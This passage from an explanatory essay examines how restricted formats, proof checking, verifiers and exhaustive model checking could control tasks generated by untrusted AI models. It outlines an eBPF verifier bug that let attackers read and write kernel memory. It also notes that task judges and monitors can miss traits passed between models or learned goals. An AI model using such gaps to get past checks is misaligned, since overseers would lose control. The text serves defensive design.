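The verifier is itself a program and has had bugs. Chen, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *eBPF Security in the Wild*, collected 2,766 eBPF vulnerabilities from 2016 to 2025, mostly from the Linux kernel's record of fixes, and attributed 520 of them to the verifier.

One of these began when Linux added a new kind of memory address that could be empty, with a value of 0. The verifier should have banned arithmetic on such an address until the program had checked whether it was empty, but the new kind was missing from the list of addresses covered by the ban. An attacker could copy the address and add 1 to the copy. If the original turned out to be 0, the verifier recorded the copy as 0 too, when it was really 1. Multiplying the copy by 5,000 gave 5,000, but the verifier still recorded 0. The attacker could use the difference to read and write memory anywhere in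 the kernel.

Far more of the vulnerabilities, 1,851, were in the part of the system that runs programs after the verifier approves them. Another 222 were in the compiler that translates approved programs into processor instructions. A correct check does not help much if the computer then runs something different, or if the program calls a kernel function with its own bug.

Researchers have tried letting programmers supply a mathematical proof so that the verifier rejects fewer safe programs. The kernel only has to check the proof, which is much easier than finding one. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in one of these proof checkers. It left some steps completely unchecked, and a forged proof could get an unsafe program accepted. They wrote a replacement and proved it correct in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Their proof still relies on other parts of the system, including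 the verifier code that generates the statement the programmer has to prove.

A task generator could work in the same way, supplying each environment with a proof that, for example, the environment never opens a file. The checker could reject any environment that came without a valid proof, so it would not have to understand every possible environment. This could control generated code even if nobody trusted the model that wrote it. It would not help with a property that nobody can state mathematically, such as whether a reward encourages cruelty.

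### Why security researchers like weak formats

The language-theoretic security (LangSec) school of thought applies similar reasoning to any data a program receives. Its home page, *The Tower of Babel*, says that recognizing valid input must be feasible. Designers should treat the valid inputs as a formal language and keep that language simple enough for a program to check each input fully before acting on any of it.

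| Kind of language | Example | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | A list of eight numbers, each within fixed limits | A fixed amount of memory |
| Deterministic context-free | Brackets nested to any depth | A stack to track which brackets are open |
| Recursively enumerable | All the programs that eventually halt | A Turing machine, which may never give an answer |

*The Halting Problems of Network Stack* argues that designers should avoid input formats so complex that checking them is undecidable. It also recommends the two simpler kinds of language because an algorithm can determine whether two descriptions of such a language accept exactly the same inputs. This matters when one program checks a message and another acts on it, because an attacker can exploit any difference in how they interpret it. Task generators have a similar weakness if a judge reads a task's English description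 while the simulator runs its code.

The slides *Stopping 0 Days with Formal Languages* describe every input as a kind of program because it influences what the receiving software does. They recommend formats so simple that any valid input is also safe to process. POET's settings fit this recommendation because the terrain code can only use them to generate ground.

But an easily checked format is not always safe. In AI Programmer's language, a simple check can confirm that every number stands for an instruction and every loop is closed, but no procedure can determine what every valid program will do.

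O'Connor (2026), in *CBCL*, shows that a weak format can still grow. CBCL is a language in which AI agents send each other messages and can invent new message types while running. Three rules keep it in the second row of the table:

- A new message type cannot refer to itself, directly or through others.
- It must stay within fixed limits on size, nesting and checking time.
- It cannot redefine the eight basic message types.

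The first rule blocks a message called "bomb" that would expand into two more bombs, and so on forever. O'Connor used Lean to prove 176 theorems about the language, including that it stays in the same class however many message types the agents add. An open-ended system can therefore keep inventing message types in a format that a computer can fully check.

The restrictions rule out some useful messages. For example, a new message type can't total the items on an invoice or check that a reply belongs to an earlier conversation. The guarantee covers only how agents read and expand messages, so two agents can accept the same message and understand it differently, and a valid message can contain a harmful request.

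### Checking every state of a small world

In a small enough world, a computer can check everything that could happen. Take a grid of 5 by 5 tiles with an agent, a box it can push, a door and a vase. The agent can stand on any of 25 tiles and face four directions. The box can be on any of the other 24 tiles, the door can be open or closed, and the vase can be intact or broken. The number of possible states is at most

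25 × 4 × 24 × 2 × 2 = 9,600.

The agent can turn left, turn right, move forward, or open or close the door. The checker begins with the starting state and lists every state the agent can reach with one action. It repeats this for each new state until it finds no more. With four actions in each of 9,600 states, this takes at most 38,400 steps. If the vase is intact in every state on the list, no agent can break it from that starting state, whatever it has learned.

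This method, a simple form of model checking, avoids the problem of emergent tasks. Adding a second agent raises the number of states to at most 883,200, and the two agents have 16 combinations of actions, so the check takes about 14 million steps. The result holds for every pair of policies the agents could develop. A designer could have found box surfing this way if hide-and-seek had been this small.

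The checker can also cover the whole parameter space. If each of the 25 tiles can have a wall, there are at most 2²⁵ layouts, or about 34 million. Checking all of them for a single agent takes about 1.3 trillion steps, or roughly 21 minutes at a billion steps per second. The designer could then allow only the layouts in which the vase is safe, which would establish a real safety bound before any training, though only for the vase.

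The number of states to check rises quickly with the number of things that can move. On the 169 free tiles of Dennis and colleagues' maze, the same world with one agent and one box has at most 454,272 states. With ten identical boxes it has about 10¹⁹, and just counting them at a billion per second would take more than 300 years. Cleverer methods can skip many states, but a world like Minecraft is far too large for any exhaustive check.

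### When a format supports a guarantee

The verifier, CBCL and the small grid suggest what a format needs to support a guarantee. Someone has to state the property precisely, as in "the vase stays intact" rather than "the task is wholesome". The format then has to limit the tasks enough that a checker can decide whether the property holds, or at least err only by rejecting safe tasks. Both the checker and the software that later runs the task have to be correct. A programming language can meet these conditions for some properties, and a format does not meet them automatically just because it is a short list of numbers.

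Someone also has to judge what a task means in order to decide which property is worth guaranteeing. Amer and colleagues point out that even perfect enforcement of a rule does not show that it was the right rule. For example, if POET's designers had rewarded kicking, its format would have guaranteed that every course rewarded it.

Control therefore depends on a task's format as well as its meaning. POET's designers had to judge only one reward formula, because the format applied it to every course. Without a restricted format, a judge has to assess every task separately and will get some of them wrong. XLand's goal vocabulary is hard to classify as a control on format or on meaning, since it limits both how designers can write a goal and what the goal can mean.

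A developer can also combine these methods. A generator might write any landscape but choose rewards only from a short list that people have approved. A model could then judge whether each reward suits its landscape, while a monitor blocks access to files and the network. The judge's task would be narrower than deciding whether an arbitrary program is harmful, and its mistakes could not give the generator control of the computer.

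All these methods examine tasks, messages or actions, so they can miss what an agent learns. A careful judge would have approved every CoinRun level, and every list of ordinary numbers that passed a trait from one model to another.
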